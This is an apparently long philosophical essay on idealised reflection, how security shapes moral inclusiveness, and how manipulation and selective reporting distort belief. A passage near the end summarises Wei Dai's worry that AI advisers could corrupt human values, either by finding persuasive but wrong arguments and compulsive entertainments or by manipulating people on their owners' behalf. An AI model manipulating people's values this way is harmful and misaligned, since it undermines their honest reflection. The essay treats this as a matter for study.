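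These are theories of wellbeing, but anyone who defines correct values by a fully informed self faces the same problems. Connie Rosati raised two of these problems in 1995, and Norlin (1995) explains them in a review. One is that the adviser may care about things that you don't. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how much this hurts, her adviser would have to empathise with them, and might then want her to stop. If she has no empathy, she may find this advice no more compelling than a chocolate-hater would find the orders of a chocolate-obsessed version of herself.

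Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change who you are. Fully appreciating either life seems to require already being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they might have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

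Sobel made a related objection in 1994. In his example, someone who had sampled many first kisses could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anybody would. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of his paper by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways a judge might sample lives. A "serial" judge lives them in turn and remembers them, so the earlier lives affect how the judge experiences the later ones. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, and so experiences each one as its owner would. But this judge may reach conflicting verdicts from inside different lives, and then needs some further way to weigh them.

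Gwern replies that these objections assume a judge who never makes mistakes. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and a rough ranking could still be useful. Gwern also describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and break ties with a points system. Norlin notes that Rosati does not prove that the adviser is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything about one's options. A theory that required only what a person can know might escape them.

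These replies help a planner, who could never have made anyone omniscient. But they also mean that information alone would not settle the design. If people can take in only part of what there is to know, someone has to choose which part, and that choice may affect what they come to value.

### Why idealise?

David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should want to improve anyone's thinking. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the argument before replying to it. If you use a watch to tell the time, you have reason to keep it charged because the time does not depend on what the watch displays. If the display *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. A realist can value clear thinking for the same reason we value accurate watches. But subjectivists hold that our responses make things valuable, so it is unclear why a calm person's responses should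 count for more than a drunk's.

Enoch thinks subjectivists therefore face a dilemma. They could let people's actual desires determine what is good, which fits the spirit of their view but gives implausible results. Or they could appeal to idealised desires, which gives better results but looks like a way to get the answers they already wanted. Enoch exempts subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, because they needn't accept the assumption, built into that idea, that there is an independent truth to track.

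Sobel answers that idealisation can aim at facts without aiming at facts about value. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants an imaginary marriage rather than the one she would get. If she knew what each option would really be like, her desires would more truly be for the options themselves.

Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure no toothpaste affects the first taste. They could do all this, and even make the test double-blind, without knowing which flavour will win or believing that one flavour is best independently of the taster.

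Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that the heart of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Sobel's reply seems right about false beliefs and poor imagination, but it offers less support for the other improvements that philosophers want. An angry man may know exactly what revenge would be like and still want it. We need a reason other than the accuracy of his forecast to trust what he will want tomorrow over what he wants now.

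### Choosing which self to trust

Carlsmith began with some sympathy for idealising subjectivism but came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard. He imagines giving himself full information, which would probably require a far larger mind, perhaps with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but says he can't explain why to the present Joe. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies. He knows he would choose the mirrors if he became galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being successfully brainwashed, so this prediction does not tell him whether to trust galaxy Joe.

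He considers three ways to pick the right idealised self. One is to find a procedure that is best regardless of the person's own attitudes, and the most promising candidate is giving the person full information. But if facts can't determine what people should want for its own sake, knowing all the facts won't resolve conflicts between their ultimate values. The order in which someone learns the facts may also matter.

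Another option is to use the procedure the person actually favours. But people may be as divided about procedures as about anything else, and it is unclear why their views about procedures should overrule their other values. Someone might enjoy a colleague's failure and wish they didn't enjoy it. Both attitudes are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority merely because it is about another desire. People can also be wrong about procedures. A person might discover that their favourite method of reflection would make them give up something they cherish, and reasonably decide to distrust the method.

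The remaining option is to use the procedure that the idealised self would favour. This test is circular and too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely praise the brainwashing for showing them the truth. Adding more checks does not obviously help. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about every step for a thousand years, he could still ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

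Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves are possible advisers, and that the person has to choose how far to trust each one. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. On this view, people are partly deciding who to be when they choose which of these selves to trust.

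This argument counts most against views that give one idealised self the final word, but it leaves room for more modest comparisons. Carlsmith himself thinks that none of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. A planner might likewise reject conditions that nearly every plausible adviser would reject, even if the advisers disagreed about which conditions were best.

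### What the practical conditions can rest on

One reply to the circularity problem is to define benign conditions by a procedure, as Habermas and the ice cream testers do. The designers can fix the rules before they know the result, which stops them from adjusting the rules to reach a conclusion they like. Fixing the rules early does not make them neutral, because someone still has to choose them. But two people who disagree about euthanasia may be able to agree on rules for discussing it, provided that neither can predict which of them the rules will favour.

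Another reply is to let reasoners approve each change before it happens. A gentle person would refuse a drug that made them cruel, and Caligula would refuse one that made him kind, so the designer would not have to choose between kindness and cruelty for them. But a realist who thinks cruelty is wrong would say that the rule protects Caligula's mistake. The rule also might not prevent drastic change through small steps, since each new self might approve the next change even though the original person would be horrified by the final result. Showing the original person that result in advance would help only if they could understand it.

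The third reply is to look for sources of error in subjects where we can check the answers. Rawls's conditions fit this approach, and he noted that they resemble the conditions for considered judgment on any topic. If exhaustion makes people worse at remembering premises and spotting contradictions in mathematics, it probably does the same in ethics. Standards of theory choice are harder to transfer to ethics. Scientists may favour simple theories because the truth about nature is often simple, but Carlsmith asks why that should make simplicity a virtue in ethics, especially if there is no independent moral truth. The approach could also miss errors peculiar to ethics, such as failing to care about distant people.

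Honesty is the best supported of the practical conditions. False beliefs lead to mistakes in every subject, and Sobel's argument gives subjectivists a reason to remove them even if there is no independent truth about value. Endorsement supports honesty less reliably, because some people would rather keep a comforting illusion.

The case for safety rests mainly on how fear affects thinking in general. Fear can make people focus on the nearest threat and forget everything else, and few would choose to settle their deepest convictions in that state. But someone who has never been in danger may not appreciate the value of security. The evidence from other subjects supports protecting people from the effects of terror while they reflect, but not keeping them ignorant of what terror is like.

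There is good reason to count more time as a benign condition, up to a point, because people who recheck their work often find mistakes. But we can't tell from any of the three replies whether a thousand years would be enough, or whether any changes after that would be corrections. If people have to endorse each step, they can at least stop when they no longer trust where the process is leading.

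Both procedural arguments and experience support open criticism. In mathematics and history, other people catch errors that authors miss, and there is no obvious reason why ethics should be different. Deciding whose criticism should count is harder. Astronomers can ignore astrologers because astrology has a poor record of prediction. Moral critics have no comparable record, so the organisers of a moral discussion have weaker grounds for excluding anyone and less to help them recognise a good objection.

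## Safety and material security

Danger makes it harder to think clearly, and it may also affect whose interests people consider at all. Someone who had learned to distrust outsiders might reason calmly and carefully and still ignore the interests of most of humanity.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call a morality "inclusivist" to the extent that it gives moral standing to strangers, foreigners and perhaps animals, and "exclusivist" to the extent that it reserves concern for one's own group. They think inclusivist morality is likely to become widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved.

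### A capacity that responds to threat

Buchanan and Powell think that humans evolved a conditional distrust of outsiders, much as some species of water flea evolved conditional armour. The fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armour takes energy to grow and slows the flea down, so a flea in safe water does better without it.

They name three conditions that would have made distrust useful to early humans. Food was scarce enough that sharing it with another group could be ruinous. Groups had no markets or security arrangements to help them deal with each other peacefully. Strangers might also bring diseases to which the group had no resistance, or live off the group without contributing. People who grow up among signs of such dangers tend to respond to outsiders with fear, anger and disgust, and more strongly as the signs multiply.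 Where the signs are missing, people can develop wider sympathies.

Fixed hostility to strangers would also have had disadvantages. Other groups could supply tools, marriage partners and allies in war, and evidence suggests that early humans traded over long distances. Buchanan and Powell infer that groups able to adjust to local conditions would have done better than groups that were always hostile. They add that their case against fixed hostility doesn't depend on this history. Even if the earliest humans lived in isolated families and helped everyone they met, and later cultures taught them to be choosier, people would still be capable of both responses.

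Safety makes wider concern possible but does not guarantee it. People also need reasons to cooperate with strangers, better moral arguments and some way of imagining other people's lives. Habits can also outlast the dangers that produced them. Buchanan and Powell cite the honour culture of the American South. Some researchers trace it to settlers who herded livestock in places without effective police, where violent retaliation deterred thieves. The culture changed slowly even after those conditions had gone.

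Some of the evidence for flexibility comes from experiments by Joseph Henrich and his collaborators, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger says in advance which offers are acceptable, and both get nothing if the proposal isn't one of them. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly than people from societies without them. This is hard to explain if evolution fixed how humans treat strangers. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of safety, because societies with developed markets also tend to have more wealth and schooling.

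### How concern for outsiders shrinks

If people's concern for outsiders depends on signs of danger, it should shrink when those signs return. Buchanan and Powell point out that racist and xenophobic behaviour tends to increase in severe economic downturns, and that hostility between groups rises when a state collapses. Outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola have also made people living far away more likely to support unusually harsh policies towards foreigners.

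People far from an outbreak are in little danger, but they may believe they are at risk, and that belief is enough to set off the response. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution has made us quick to form such beliefs, because trusting a killer could be fatal for an early human, while avoiding a harmless stranger meant only a missed opportunity.

We can put this as a simple calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a stranger is dangerous, *L* the cost of trusting a dangerous stranger, and *m* the cost of avoiding a harmless one. Avoiding strangers is the cheaper policy if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*m*, which is the same as:

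*q* > *m* / (*L* + *m*)

If *L* is 99 times *m*, avoiding strangers is the better policy once more than one in a hundred is dangerous. At two in a hundred, someone who follows this policy avoids 98 harmless people for every two dangerous ones. Police and hospitals can make a mistake less harmful. If they cut *L* to nine times *m*, the threshold rises to one in ten.

A low threshold would help to explain why leaders find fear so useful. A politician would only have to persuade people that slightly more foreigners are dangerous than they had supposed, not that most are. Buchanan and Powell say leaders can do this by creating real danger, provoking a conflict that destroys the institutions that kept the peace, or by faking signs of danger. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as a deadly bacillus and as plague-carrying rats, and the propaganda that fuelled the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches.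 A manual for teachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

The supposed outsiders can be members of the same society. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century described people with allegedly inferior genes as carriers of disease and calculated how much their descendants would cost everyone else. People who wrongly believe that a neighbouring group is hostile can also make it hostile by arming themselves, because the neighbours may take the weapons as proof of hostility and do the same.

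The theory is hard to test because an imagined danger has the same effect as a real one. If a rich and peaceful society persecutes a minority, a defender of the theory can always say that the persecutors must have felt threatened. Buchanan and Powell reply that a theory can be worth having for the range of facts it explains, even if no single observation could refute it. That may satisfy a historian, but anyone who wants to use the theory to judge an environment needs a way to measure how threatened people feel before any persecution starts.

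### Security and values in surveys

In *Cultural Evolution*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart uses opinion surveys to argue for a similar connection. His central idea is "existential security", the feeling that one can take survival for granted. He thinks insecure people unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders, a response he calls the Authoritarian Reflex. People who grow up secure care more about freedom and self-expression, and are more tolerant of foreigners and gay people.

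Inglehart's early evidence came from six West European societies in 1970. He classed people as "materialists" if they prioritized economic and physical security, and as "post-materialists" if they prioritized autonomy and self-expression. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* reports that materialists were 12 times as numerous as post-materialists among people aged 65 or older. Among those born after the Second World War, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

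Inglehart reports that the population as a whole became less materialist over the 35 years after 1970, as he had predicted. If people simply became more materialist with age, the young of 1970 would have come to resemble their grandparents, and the population would have stayed much the same. The change supports an effect of upbringing, but it doesn't show which part of the upbringing was responsible, since the postwar generation also had more education and grew up with television.

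Between 1981 and 2014, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study carried out hundreds of surveys in more than 100 countries, which contain over 90 per cent of the world's population. Inglehart found that more secure societies placed more emphasis on self-expression and tolerance. At the other extreme, Inglehart, Moaddel and Tessler (2006), in *Xenophobia and In-Group Solidarity in Iraq*, found more xenophobia in Iraq than in any of the other 84 societies with comparable data. But foreign armies had invaded Iraq in 2003, and that alone might have increased hostility to foreigners.

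Surveys of individuals can avoid some of the problems of comparing whole countries. In *Evidence on the nature of sectarian animosity from a geographically representative survey*, Christia, Dekeyser and Knox surveyed more than 4,000 devout Shia Muslims in Iran and Iraq. Hostility to other sects was associated with economic deprivation, as Inglehart would expect, but also with disillusionment with politics and a lack of contact with people outside the sect. Either of these might explain the hostility just as well as poverty does.

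### Countries are not independent

Comparisons between countries have a statistical weakness, because countries are often not independent data points. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but both inherited their similar languages and customs from the same Polynesian population, so they should not be counted as two independent confirmations of a theory. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other because they copy one another and share a climate.

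Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, examined 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8 per cent tried to correct for this non-independence. They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two characteristics had no effect on each other. A standard test should give a false positive about 5 per cent of the time, but it did so up to 36 per cent of the time when both characteristics strongly followed cultural ancestry, and up to 77 per cent when both were strongly clustered geographically. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations and found that half were compatible with no relationship.

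The criticism applies to Inglehart's comparisons between countries, because shared ancestry accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the national differences on his scale from survival to self-expression values. His correlations may still hold, but the large number of countries supports them less than it seems to, and his comparisons of generations within the same countries deserve more weight.

This problem has affected research on disease more. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, whose work Buchanan and Powell draw on, propose that people in places with many parasites avoid outsiders because a group that resists local diseases may still be vulnerable to foreign ones. As *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* reports, Fincher and his colleagues found that infectious disease predicted collectivism, which emphasises loyalty and conformity to the group, even after they allowed for national income,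 inequality and population density. In *Pathogens and Politics*, Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld (2013) found that infectious disease also predicted authoritarian personalities and governments, and that the link with authoritarian rule held in a sample of traditional small-scale societies.

Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the national comparisons for 50 states in *Parasites and politics*. Once they corrected for ancestry and distance, the links between parasites and authoritarianism or democracy became weak or disappeared. Parasites still predicted collectivism, but no better than climate, population size or the diversity of other species did. They also warn that samples of small-scale societies contain related cultures, even though researchers chose the samples to limit this problem. *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* likewise reports that epidemics and natural disasters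 do not predict collectivism.

These results weaken the disease part of Buchanan and Powell's theory, but have less bearing on the parts about scarcity and conflict. Talk of infection may also still stir up hatred, even if parasites did not shape national cultures.

### More inclusive or more accurate?

Even if security makes people more tolerant, it doesn't follow that secure people have more accurate moral beliefs. A survey can record whether someone would accept a foreign neighbour but not whether they should, so we can count secure people as better reasoners only if we already think the inclusive answer is right.

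Many people are confident that inclusiveness is right, at least about race, but they can't draw that confidence from the surveys. If growing up safe makes people inclusive whether or not inclusion is correct, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the effects of the new tax, and the views of safe people are not evidence either way. The water fleas illustrate the problem, since each form suits its own water and neither is more correct. Someone who thinks we owe most to our family and compatriots could accept all of Buchanan and Powell's psychology and conclude that comfort makes people forget their obligations. Buchanan and Powell also deny that more inclusion is always better, and say that a full theory must do justice to special ties.

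According to Inglehart, tolerance of homosexuality first spread slowly, as younger generations replaced older ones. Once people in rich countries saw it as the dominant view, the pressure to conform, which had held the change back, began to speed it up. Those who became tolerant at that point may have been right, but they might have followed the majority just as readily toward intolerance. If Inglehart is correct, a small difference in security could also tip a whole society from one view to the other, even though its effect on individuals is only gradual.

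The case for accuracy is stronger where people exclude others because of factual mistakes. Buchanan and Powell describe a common tendency to conclude from one violent outsider that the whole group is violent, but not to generalise from an outsider's good deeds. Eugenicists believed that poverty and drunkenness came from simple hereditary traits. These are errors on any moral view, and a person who avoids them can reason from better premises. Buchanan and Powell also cite research that links exclusivist attitudes to dogmatism and an unwillingness to notice contradictions in one's own beliefs. If threat causes the dogmatism, safety should improve moral reasoning in general. But dogmatism could instead make people see threats more readily.

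Some of the change may not involve learning anything. In the calculation about strangers, a person could know exactly how many were harmless and still have good reason to avoid them all. When police and hospitals reduce the harm a mistake would do, that person can reasonably be friendlier without changing any beliefs.

### Insight without safety

Buchanan and Powell claim only that security is necessary for inclusive morality to become widespread and stable. Some people can reason well about morality without being safe. Enslaved people could see that slavery was wrong when many of their prosperous owners could not, and their suffering gave them evidence that the owners preferred to ignore.

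However, enslaved people were condemning a wrong done to themselves, which is different from caring about outsiders while under threat. The village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon in wartime France is a better test of the latter. Its inhabitants hid Jewish refugees from the Nazis at great risk to themselves. Many were Protestants whose ancestors had been persecuted, and the memory of that persecution seems to have made them more sympathetic to the refugees.

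Concern for animals also appeared long before any society was rich. Some Jains, Hindus and Buddhists have avoided meat for many centuries. Buchanan and Powell suggest that they did so to escape the cycle of reincarnation, and perhaps not because they thought animals mattered in themselves. This may be true of some believers, but it doesn't explain why killing an animal would make escape harder. One natural answer is that people already thought killing animals was wrong.

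Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after the Second World War, when much of both countries lay in ruins. People may have learned from defeat what was wrong with their former governments. But MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, list this among cases in which outside pressure changed a society's professed values and eventually its beliefs. Inglehart's work suggests that prosperity then helped such changes last, since the generation that grew up after the war was the most committed to self-expression. People could have recognized the error because of the war, even if they needed security to avoid repeating it.

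### Comfort and factory farming

Buchanan and Powell find campaigns for animal welfare especially encouraging because the impetus came from people outside the mistreated group. But over the same period, societies began to treat far more animals badly. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Prosperity probably contributed to both the campaigns and the growth of factory farming, since it gave people time to think about animal welfare and money to buy more meat.

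If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, some of the safest societies in history have done them an enormous wrong. A person who thinks chickens have no moral standing will not count this as a failure. But many people who buy chicken also say they oppose cruelty to animals, so safety has not been enough to make them act on their own beliefs.

The theory of threat is little help here, because people confine chickens to make meat cheap, not out of fear. Becoming more secure doesn't remove that motive. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that earlier victims of discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of these things, so people can keep mistreating them without being confronted by them.

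### Would abundance make people generous?

Great wealth might make people more generous because they would sacrifice less by giving. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this possibility because they expect advanced artificial intelligence to make the people who run society millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. A tenth house usually adds much less to its owner's life than the first, but someone who wants to save lives may care about the thousandth life as much as the first. As people grow richer, the argument goes, they will run out of worthwhile things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others.

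For example, suppose that a person's satisfaction is ln(*c*) + *a*/*K*, where *c* is what they spend on themselves each year, *a* is what they spend on others, and *K* is larger for people who care less about others. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1/*c* and an extra dollar spent on others adds 1/*K*, so they spend only on themselves until *c* reaches *K* and give away the rest. If *K* is 10 million dollars, a person with 10 million a year gives nothing. With 20 million they give half, and with a billion they give 99 per cent.

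MacAskill and Moorhouse think the argument shows only that most resources will go to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, and these may not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more galaxies for a private collection. We can add a term *g*/*J* to the formula, where *g* is spending on galaxies. If *J* is smaller than *K*, the person spends every dollar beyond the first *J* on galaxies and nothing on other people. Rich people may also compete for status, which they can never secure for good because their rivals grow richer too. Others may spend their fortunes on a mistaken ideology.

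Current giving does little to support the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about 16 trillion dollars. At a real return of 5 per cent, billionaires could give away 800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but they give only about 50 billion, or 6 per cent of that return. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller share of what they have than poorer people do.

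The billionaire figure is a rough guide. Some billionaires intend to give their money away later or when they die, and the figure excludes anyone who has already given away enough to no longer be a billionaire. Those who remain may also be unusually fond of making money. Still, if the desire for personal spending ran out quickly, people with several billion dollars would probably give more than this.

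Abundance might not even make most people feel safe. Inglehart notes that in the United States, the heads of major corporations earned 20 times as much as their average employee in 1965 and 354 times as much in 2012. In *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties*, Inglehart and Norris argue that almost all the gains from 35 years of growth in the rich democracies went to those at the top, while less educated people became less secure. They argue that this insecurity turned people against outsiders and made them more willing to support authoritarian parties.

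## Freedom from manipulation

Safety alone does not protect people from manipulation while they work out their values. A politician who makes up a plague to turn voters against foreigners changes the voters' views without giving them a good reason. Even in a society with no plagues or enemies, people can do much the same to one another with flattery, ridicule or a misleading story.

A good environment would let in teachers and critics and keep out manipulators, but it is surprisingly hard to say what distinguishes them.

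### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of reasons to give her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her judgment so that she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulative, but the tactics seem to have little in common.

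One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, but flattery can manipulate people who are still able to reason. Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence is hidden. This fits many tricks but not nagging, which can be manipulative without being hidden. Others count every non-rational influence as manipulation, which includes too much. For example, asking a bully to imagine being the victim appeals to feeling as well as argument, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

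Another proposal is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. In Claudia Mills's version, the manipulator offers reasons he knows are bad as if they were good. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails, even though it covers many standard cases. One difficulty is that nagging someone or threatening to sulk can be manipulative without making the person believe or feel anything inappropriate.

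Those tactics fit a third proposal, that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. A patient might take a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. But the proposal doesn't cover Iago, who ruins Othello by deceiving him. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, while others conclude that no definition covers every case.

Suppose a father tells his daughter that a boy pulled the wings off flies and died of a fever they gave him. She concludes that cruelty to animals is wrong, and let us assume she is right. She thought hard about the story and felt no pressure, so what her father did is clearly manipulation only on the trickery account. It could be manipulation despite the good result, since on Massimo Renzo's view a manipulator may get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. If the girl later learns that flies don't carry that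 fever, she may give up her conclusion. Her reason also gives her no grounds for being kind to animals that can't make her ill.

Suppose a lobbyist for a cosmetics company tells voters that sponges are animals, that sponges feel nothing, and that some animals therefore feel nothing. The argument is sound, but he uses it because he expects it to make voters less worried about tests on rabbits. He hides this intention and directs their attention to the wrong animal, so the first two accounts both give grounds for objecting to what he did, though not to the argument itself. Michael Klenk's account explains the case well. He thinks manipulators disregard whether their methods reveal reasons to the people they influence, and the lobbyist would have used a bad argument if it had worked better.

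On Mills's account, someone who gave voters the sponge argument because he sincerely thought it settled the question of rabbits would not be manipulating them, but they would be just as badly misled. Even an environment with no dishonest people could therefore change people's views in ways that don't depend on the reasons for those views.

### Why moral views may be vulnerable

Experience reveals fewer mistakes in ethics than in engineering, so a person who spreads false moral beliefs is less likely to be found out. Moral arguments can also be long. If a listener judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of judging all ten steps of an argument correctly is only about 60 per cent. A manipulator needs only one argument to succeed, and can improve the odds by trying many. If a manipulator produces a thousand flawed arguments for a false conclusion,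 a careful listener who would catch the flaw in 99 per cent of them would still miss it in about ten.

People also reward each other for holding moral views. A student who doubts a cause that all her friends support may lose them if she says so, and may find it easier to stop doubting than to keep pretending. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety, discussed with Forethought how competition for status distorts morally important decisions. Social rewards probably make it easy for a person's own group to shape her moral convictions and hard for an outsider to change them.

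### Helpful advisers and hostile ones

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai describes how AI advisers might corrupt human values by accident or on purpose. The accidental kind resembles the way a machine learning program that recognises animals in photographs often fails on pictures unlike those it learned from. People can also deliberately construct pictures that fool the program. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar weaknesses.

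An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could end up searching for those weaknesses. It might discover an entertainment that people can't put down. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but very persuasive. It could also give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer fitted their situation. A devoted human tutor does the same kind of search more slowly when trying one argument after another until the pupil agrees.

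Dai's other problem concerns AI systems whose owners want to change other people's values for their own benefit. He thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure success, by checking whether the target now accepts the values or behaves in ways more useful to them. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and philosophers still disagree about how to do that. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, even with other humans, who might be repeating what an AI told them. But Dai thinks this would badly damage their moral development.

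Dai adds that someone with simple values has an advantage over someone whose values are complex and uncertain. This is presumably because a person who wants only one thing can reject every argument against it, whereas an uncertain person has to keep listening. But the attacker's advantage may be smaller than Dai suggests, because it is much harder to check what someone will value in ten years than what they say today.

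An idea can also damage reflection when nobody is trying to change anyone's values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists "memetic hazards" among the "blockers" that could prevent a good future even if groups with different values were ready to compromise. One such hazard would be an idea that spreads well and discourages people from re-examining it, such as a creed that treats doubt as a sin. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of people outside the creed join it and 0.2 per cent of its members leave. Whether or not the creed is true, it will eventually include about 91 per cent of the population, because at that share as many people leave as join.

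### Misleading people with genuine results

In 1953, American tobacco companies agreed to use science of their own to fight the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The next year, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies, including some the industry had not funded. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used a mathematical model to show that this tactic can deceive people who respond rationally to everything they hear.

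In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Treatment B is in fact slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. They proceed as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random probability that B is better.
2. Those who put this probability above one half test B, and the others use A.
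3. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone revises their probability by Bayes's rule.
4. They repeat the process until all of them are 99 per cent sure of B, or until all of them prefer A and so learn nothing more about B.

Weatherall and colleagues then added policy makers, who listen to some of the scientists but run no tests, and a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that favour A. The propagandist never invents or alters results. In many simulations, the scientists correctly settled on B while the policy makers became almost certain of A.

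A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that B works 55 per cent of the time, and that the only other possibility anyone considers is 45 per cent. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of B by 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. Ten scientists each treat ten patients, and their numbers of successes are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Chance alone makes about a quarter of such small trials favour A, so these results are quite ordinary. The propagandist passes on the first three. A policy maker who starts out 25 per cent confident in B ends up as follows:

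| What the policy maker hears | Successes | Failures | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two typical scientists, with 5 and 6 successes | 11 | 9 | 33% |
| The same two and the propagandist | 22 | 28 | 9% |
| All ten scientists | 55 | 45 | 71% |
| All ten and the propagandist | 66 | 64 | 33% |

The last row counts three trials twice, once from the scientists and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this because repetition makes evidence more influential in practice. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less power but the results were otherwise similar.

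If the same results arrived in five rounds, scientists who began undecided and saw everything would give odds of about 23,000 to 1 in favour of B. The policy maker who heard from two scientists and the propagandist would give odds of about 1,200 to 1 against it.

The model can also be used to estimate how much manipulation a policy maker can withstand. An average trial has one more success than failure, while the propagandist's three trials together have eight more failures than successes. A policy maker who hears from seven average scientists will therefore drift towards the false view, and one who hears from nine will drift towards the true one. Near that threshold, a small change in the environment reverses the final belief. Extra time helps only a policy maker who is already drifting towards the true view. In the simulations, when policy makers were drifting towards the false view, they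 did worse if the scientists took longer to agree.

Propagandists can also run their own trials and publish only the ones they like. This works best when each trial is as small as possible. With a thousand patients, they could run a thousand trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures. Even an honest journalist who reports one result for each side can do some harm. In the model, this never turned policy makers against B, but it often made them much slower to accept it.

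### Questions without experiments

Manipulating people by selecting which results they see works best when the question is hard, each study is small, many people are producing studies and the audience hears from few of them. Moral philosophy seems to meet all these conditions. Most arguments and intuitions give only weak support to a theory, honest philosophers disagree, and few people read much of what they write. A government that wanted its citizens to ignore foreigners could reprint sincere essays by philosophers who think we owe foreigners little.

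It could also fund those philosophers. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his findings drew attention away from cigarettes. His work served the same purpose as the lobbyist's argument about sponges.

In the model, policy makers who see all the results tend to reach the truth because the results depend on how well B works. This reassuring finding is harder to transfer to ethics. If moral intuitions don't depend on moral truth, people could read every essay ever written and still be wrong. Removing the propagandist would restore the community's honest opinion, but that opinion might come from a shared prejudice. Larger studies weaken a medical propagandist's influence, but surveying more people with the same upbringing would only measure their prejudice more precisely.

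A policy maker can check an argument but can't rerun a trial, and repeating a bad argument doesn't make it stronger. So when a question depends on one decisive argument that readers can follow, they are probably less vulnerable to manipulation than the model implies.

The policy makers also never consider that someone may have chosen what they see. Suppose one of them hears only from the propagandist and takes the three unfavourable trials at face value. Her confidence in B falls from 25 to 6 per cent. If she knew there had been ten trials and that the propagandist passed on every result favouring A, she could infer that the other seven did not favour A, and her confidence would rise to about 52 per cent. In ethics, though, nobody knows how many good arguments there are, so readers can't tell how many a propagandist has left out.

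### Are people good at detecting manipulation?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber think people are much warier than this model assumes. If believing others had regularly harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop listening. Human communication lasted only because listeners learned to reject much of what might harm them. Mercier and Sperber call this ability epistemic vigilance. People compare claims with what they already believe, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well.

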